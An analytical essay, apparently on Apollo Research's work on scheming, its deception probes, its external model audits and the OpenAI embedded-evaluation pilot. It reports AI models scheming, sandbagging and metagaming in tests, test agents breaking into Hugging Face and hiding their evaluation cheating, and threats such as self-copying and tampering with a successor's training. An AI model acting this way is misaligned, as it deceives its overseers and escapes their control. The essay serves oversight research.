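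Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (January 2026) gives three reasons to expect worse behaviour with scale. Long tasks reward models for gathering resources and bending rules. Imperfect oversight reinforces the misbehaviour it misses. A capable model may also work out what its overseers want to see and supply it. Apollo chose to study this last problem because it is the least understood. It hopes to find regularities that predict how the problem grows with model size or the amount of training, and calls this a bet. So far it has shown an upward trend within o3's training, which is far short of a law that covers future models. Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours that a very large programme of this kind should start immediately because the opportunity may not last.

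### Are the tests too contrived?

Summerfield and colleagues object that research on scheming relies on anecdotes and attributes human traits to models too readily. They also say it often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, and has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They think the experiments often seem alarming because of their cover stories. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also informed it that another was better, the model might waver between them. That experiment would have the same formal structure as many scheming experiments, but nobody would call the model's behavior a threat to humanity.

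This objection fits the December 2024 study well. A model told that nothing matters except its goal may be following instructions when it gets around an obstacle. Summerfield and colleagues also quote Apollo's statement that the transcripts show models "understand that they are scheming" as an example of language the evidence does not support. In the ape research, the psychologist Herb Terrace found that trainers had been unconsciously cueing the chimpanzee Nim to make the right signs. A strongly worded prompt could cue a model in the same way.

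According to Apollo's January 2026 agenda, the early tests were contrived because older models had little sense of their situation and rarely thought beyond the task in front of them. Researchers had to spell out the circumstances to see anything at all. Recent models reason about oversight without such help, so evaluators can withdraw it, as Hobbhahn had planned in 2023. This explanation doesn't make the early results more informative.

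The later experiments are a better reply, because they include the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning in both directions, reversed which score would block deployment, and gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. Both copies got the same task, so obedience to the prompt cannot explain the difference between 87% and 9%. The complaint about reading motives into text is harder to answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concede that they could not tell from o3's reasoning why it took misaligned actions.

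### The interpretability projects

The founders had hoped to answer such questions by looking inside the models. Apollo had kept this work private for its first six months because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable models. It later said that losing feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, but it was unsure whether secrecy had been the wrong choice given what it knew then.

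The most ambitious early project started from the fact that many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour. Some of what researchers see inside a network therefore makes no difference to its output. The Local Interaction Basis was a method for describing a network's activity in new terms that leave out the irrelevant parts and make each remaining feature interact with only a few others, which should make the network easier to understand. Apollo reported mostly negative results in 2024, although it still thought the theory useful.

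Another project worked on sparse dictionary learning, an existing tool that describes a network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Dictionaries are usually trained to reproduce the activity accurately, so some entries may represent detail that the network never uses. Dan Braun and colleagues at Apollo instead trained dictionaries end to end, so that the network would give the same output when it ran on the reconstructed activity. Apollo considered this an improved training method.

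A dictionary can show which features are active without showing how the network computes them, so by late 2024 Apollo was trying to take apart the network's parameters. Parameter decomposition looks for a small set of simple subnetworks that together give the shortest description of how the network turns inputs into outputs. Apollo had encouraging results, but only on toy networks designed to test the method. It published a first version of the method in January 2025.

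Sharkey took this work to Goodfire and was already there when Filan interviewed him in June 2025 for *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* credits Sharkey's team with two successors to the original method, and in May 2026 he posted on LessWrong about interpreting the parameters of language models. Another company thus took Apollo's most basic interpretability research beyond toy networks.

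### The probe study

The two arms came closest to being combined in early 2025, when Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo tested whether a model's internal activity reveals deception. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model processes the same factual statement twice, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to deceive. The probe learns to tell the two cases apart from the activations, excluding those from the end of the statement, where it becomes true or false. Since the words are identical, the probe has to pick up some trace of the instruction to deceive.

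Apollo trained its probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public, and tested them on the insider-trading scenario from 2023 and on sandbagging. The probes scored above 0.96 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one; guessing would score 0.5. That is high for probes trained on plain factual statements, but they sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and Apollo had already concluded from preliminary results that such probes were "not reliable enough on their own".

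Others have since found larger problems. Natarajan and colleagues used Apollo's original instructions to train a probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. It averaged 0.689 but scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set in which models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned. Probes trained on the same kind of data they were tested on nearly always succeeded, so the model does contain a signal of deception, but the single probe did not detect it in every set. *Did you lie?* (2026) cites similar problems with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

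A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when its false alarm rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified information with an AUROC of 0.979. When the researchers set it to raise false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the cases, and at 2% it caught 56.8%. Even a 1% false alarm rate might be too high for a company that monitors millions of interactions.

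Smith, Chughtai (formerly of Apollo) and Nanda (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In fictional scenarios like the insider-trading one, a model might be trying to mislead someone or might be playing a character. Apollo's two arms did not provide independent evidence, because the behavioural tests supplied the probe's examples of deception. Any doubt about whether those tests show real deception therefore also applies to the probe.

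### Did the arms ever join?

Apollo has not published the suite of evaluations its founders planned, which would combine behavioural tests with interpretability. Its public summaries of pre-release tests, from GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, describe what models did and wrote, and none mentions evidence from their activations. In the 2025 study with OpenAI, Apollo had temporary access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. In the reward-seeking study, the researchers went further and fine-tuned unreleased versions of o3. The founders had wanted to use fine-tuning from the start, and Apollo has kept that part of the plan, but fine-tuning changes a model without explaining its internal computations.

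The plan seems to have lapsed without an announcement. In December 2024 Apollo still wanted to become the main centre outside the large AI companies for improving interpretability methods, and to make evaluations of model internals a required safety tool. Its May 2026 update describes work on scheming, monitoring and governance, and mentions no interpretability team. Of the first ten papers on its research page, only the January 2025 one on parameter decomposition is labelled "Interpretability". The remaining interest in internals is more practical, with the January 2026 agenda listing interventions on them as one of several ways to reduce evaluation awareness, alongside more realistic tests and implanted false beliefs.

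Developers, who have full access to their own models, have gone further in combining the two kinds of evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, where monitoring the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when there was no mention of grading in the prompt or the model's reasoning. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic altered the model's internal representation of the grader, and its behaviour changed.

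### Are internals necessary?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once held a view similar to the founders', that evaluators would have to look inside a model to catch a capable deceiver. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that people who hold this view apply a double standard, because they take the flaws of behavioural tests seriously but assume that interpretability has no equally deep ones. Current tools describe a network only approximately, and to prove that a model contains no deception, researchers would have to know that they had missed nothing. Nanda expects that, without a breakthrough, neither approach will be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, and recommends combining many imperfect methods.

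One reader saw a case for studying internals because companies put heavy pressure on what their models say, so a model could learn to sound friendly while its internal activity remained more revealing. Another largely agreed with Nanda about interpretability but had doubts about one alternative, monitoring a model's written reasoning, because future models might reason in ways people cannot read. Nanda has not given up on internals, and told 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes".

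Apollo's record supports Nanda on what has worked so far. Nanda's list of promising methods that need no interpretability includes editing a model's reasoning so that it concludes it is not being tested, and fine-tuning it to hold misleading beliefs. Apollo and OpenAI got their clearest evidence about why models behave well from variants of these two methods. The probes added a useful signal but could not settle whether a model is deceptive.

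The founders were right that behavioural tests would become harder to trust. One of the successful methods, editing a model's reasoning, may not last because it works only while that reasoning is readable and affects what the model does. In the log-falsification test, misaligned actions nearly disappeared along with the written metagaming, and researchers cannot tell from the output alone whether o3 became more honest or only less open. Examining the model's internals could help here. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are using cases where models still write down their metagaming to check other ways of detecting it, before it stops being visible.

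## Did it become an outside auditor and an adviser to governments?

### Access to models

In its one-year update, Apollo Research (2024) listed two early assignments of the kind its founders had wanted. OpenAI had let Apollo attack a fine-tuning service to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, before customers could use it. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had hired Apollo to build evaluations of models' ability to deceive. Apollo had also advised an AI company, which it did not name, on the part of the company's safety policy about deceptive alignment.

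After that, Apollo Research began routinely testing leading companies' models around their release as an outside auditor, though most of the models were OpenAI's. The list in its *Scheming research* has 16 entries between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve are for OpenAI models, three for Anthropic's and one for Meta's. In December 2024 Apollo had also mentioned a growing partnership with Google DeepMind and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft, but none of their models is on the list.

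Apollo's access was limited at first. When it tested o1 in 2024, it could not read the model's reasoning and had to ask o1 to summarise it. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI warned that these summaries might not be faithful. By 2025 Apollo could temporarily read the hidden reasoning of o1's successors.

Apollo came closest to influencing a release decision in May 2025. It had tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests, which it attributed to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions. It trained the model further and released a later version, but it might well have done so without Apollo's advice.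 Apollo's published finding covers only the early version, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the released model was better.

In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without many more experiments.

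Apollo has also changed how it words its conclusions about OpenAI's models. In late 2025 it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 were probably incapable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming. In February 2026 it reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored near-perfectly on tests of sabotaging AI research, above the human baselines. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it said only that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the models it used for comparison, which is reassuring only if those models were safe.

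### Why test more than the finished model?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the evaluation and spent days trying to hide it.

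An outside test shortly before release could not have prevented this, because the harm happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to support an argument that others had already made, and gives three reasons why testing a finished model is too little:

- Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might set up copies of itself that nobody supervises, or tamper with the training of its successor.
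- Risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

For the last reason, Apollo Research (2026) also argued in a May governance paper that evaluators need white-box access, as its founders had said in 2023.

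Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published on 5 July, sets out more exactly when a test of the final model would miss scheming. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and evaluators cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Even then, an earlier version may have shown the problem before further training hid it, though looking earlier doesn't help if the scheming is undetectable throughout training. Apollo was very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, but thought even a plausible chance justified looking.

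Apollo proposed three levels of inspection. Evaluators could test intermediate versions of the model. They could examine the training data and training tasks to learn whether training had rewarded scheming or whether scheming appeared only in artificial tests. Or they could review the developer's decisions during training.

That review matters because developers keep fixing the problems they see. Suppose a model's written reasoning looks alarming and the developer adds training examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but enough of them in effect train the model to write reassuring thoughts. The final model then looks safe whether or not its aims have changed, and an outsider would need a record of the fixes to judge how much to trust it.

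Developers already study their own training runs and know them far better than any outsider could. Apollo argued for outside assessments anyway, because developers mostly look for problems that make the product worse, their alignment teams are short of time, and outsiders have little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself. It also argued that outside assessments can run alongside training without delaying a release. Apollo has a stake in this argument, since it said in the same article that it intended to do such work, but its point about credibility doesn't depend on that stake and applies equally to any competent outsider.

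### The four claims

By the autumn Apollo was calling for embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access to its training, testing and internal use of models. On 1 October it published Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which narrows the question to whether models ever try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control. To continue developing advanced AI safely, it says, a developer must be able to claim with confidence that:

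1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning that leads to subversion.

In its 2024 work on safety cases, Apollo thought the science was too immature to base a case on a model's alignment. The new claims mostly concern what a model is inclined to do, the part of the argument Apollo had set aside in that work. The claims also depend on one another. A clean record of internal use means little if monitors would have missed an attempt, as does a clean test result if the model recognised the test. Much therefore depends on whether people can still follow a model's reasoning.

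Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the idea as a good first step but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

### The pilot at OpenAI

The proposal came at a good moment. Anthropic had promised to give independent evaluators the access an employee has, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" too. Ten days later OpenAI said that outside groups would assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

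On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the partners as Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people would work within OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access", and investigate all four claims.

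*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

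Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers should therefore be able to tell roughly where the reports have gaps, though not always what is missing.

For the first stage, OpenAI said it would give Apollo access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of interventions during training. It said Apollo would also have access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, computing power, and researchers who could explain the context. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the arrangement as deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

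Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise. One was Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, which Fortune (2026) describes as a collective of independent researchers who traced unauthorised actions by what appeared to be OpenAI's agents on a series of websites. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx objected that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which an employee with a complaint is unlikely to welcome.

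OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI might plausibly be meeting its separate commitments under the White House Accord, but not what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo had likewise said the terms of its pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

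Mowshowitz's case for still accepting them is that the partners are credible, the questions are valuable, and nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of it. Apollo had given another reason in July. Evaluators cannot learn to assess training runs without access to some, while developers hesitate to give access to people who have not yet learned. Apollo suggested starting with small pilots, in which a developer might share only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints, or let evaluators practise on an old training run.

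By early December the two sides disagreed in public about how small this pilot was. The press reports are based on a social media post by Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who replied that the post mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and was an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Nightingale wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, and too little to assess Apollo's four claims.

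If Meinke's description is right, the pilot resembles the narrow exercise that Apollo recommended in July as a way of developing methods. But Apollo is now supposed to assess claims about training, evaluations and internal use, and examining one part of one training run cannot support those claims. Finding subversion there could refute a claim, but finding none would be little evidence about the rest of what the claims cover.

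The terms also did some good. Apollo had made the right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement, and Meinke complained publicly within three weeks of the announcement, even though Apollo depends on OpenAI for access.

### Advising governments

Apollo had employed someone full-time on policy since the summer of 2023. That October it published recommendations for the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November. At the summit, its researchers showed officials the insider-trading experiment with GPT-4. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, cited the work in a speech on AI and the law, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio cited it in a statement for a Senate forum.

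Over the following year the team answered requests for information from the American standards agency NIST, from Singapore and from a United Nations advisory body. It visited Washington and met congressional staff, the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Commerce. Apollo Research's *Our current policy positions* also lists meetings with the EU AI Office and other regulators. By the end of 2024 Charlotte Stix headed the team, and Apollo was helping to draft the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act.

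In 2025 the team published two long reports. In the first, on internal deployment, they warned that companies could use their most capable systems to speed up their own research, out of sight of the public and regulators. A scheming system might then gain influence over its successors, or a company might gain power that nobody outside could check. In the second, they graded loss of control by how severe and lasting it is. They recommended limiting where companies deploy a system, what tools it has and what it may do with them, because companies can set those limits without knowing whether the system is aligned.

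Apollo did a lot for a small team, but there is little evidence that it changed any policy. Gensler's speech shows that a senior official knew of the experiment. The British contract is stronger evidence because a government paid for Apollo's expertise, though it bought tests, not policy advice. The final Code of Practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, as Apollo would have wished, but this is hard to credit to Apollo because nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the drafting. The companies' promises about embedded evaluators are just as hard to credit to it. Apollo had called for outsiders to assess training runs two months before Altman's promise, but others had long criticised testing only finished models, and the Hugging Face break-in happened between Apollo's call and Altman's promise.

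Apollo wrote in July that regulation could make assessments of training runs mandatory, but probably not in time, so it concentrated on what developers might accept voluntarily.

### The Senate testimony

Hobbhahn testified on 30 September 2026, at the same hearing as Painter. Hobbhahn's message, explained in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), was that capabilities are improving faster than alignment, while the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. As evidence of the first trend, Hobbhahn cited a test in which Claude models speed up the code that trains a small model. The models made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

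Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. Researchers could train other models to translate it, but Hobbhahn considered that very brittle. Liu reports that Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring during training, testing and deployment, and preserving people's ability to inspect models' reasoning.

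In 2023 the founders promised that if their tools proved insufficient, they would say so publicly and oppose the development and deployment of potentially dangerous models. Apollo has kept the first part of that promise. It declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote that tests of final models would be insufficient to assess scheming risks, and Hobbhahn later told a Senate subcommittee that detection was failing.

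There is less evidence for the second half. The recommendations Liu reports would add scrutiny of development but not stop any of it. Four days after publishing its July article on the limits of final tests, Apollo reported that it had found no substantially higher risk in GPT-5.6 Sol than in earlier models. It came closest to the old promise on 1 October, when it made the four claims a condition of continuing safely. Hobbhahn told the Senate that nobody can reliably monitor reasoning that people cannot read. A developer whose model reasons this way therefore could not confidently make the claim about detection. Apollo's condition implies that this developer should stop, but Apollo has so far asked for better access instead.
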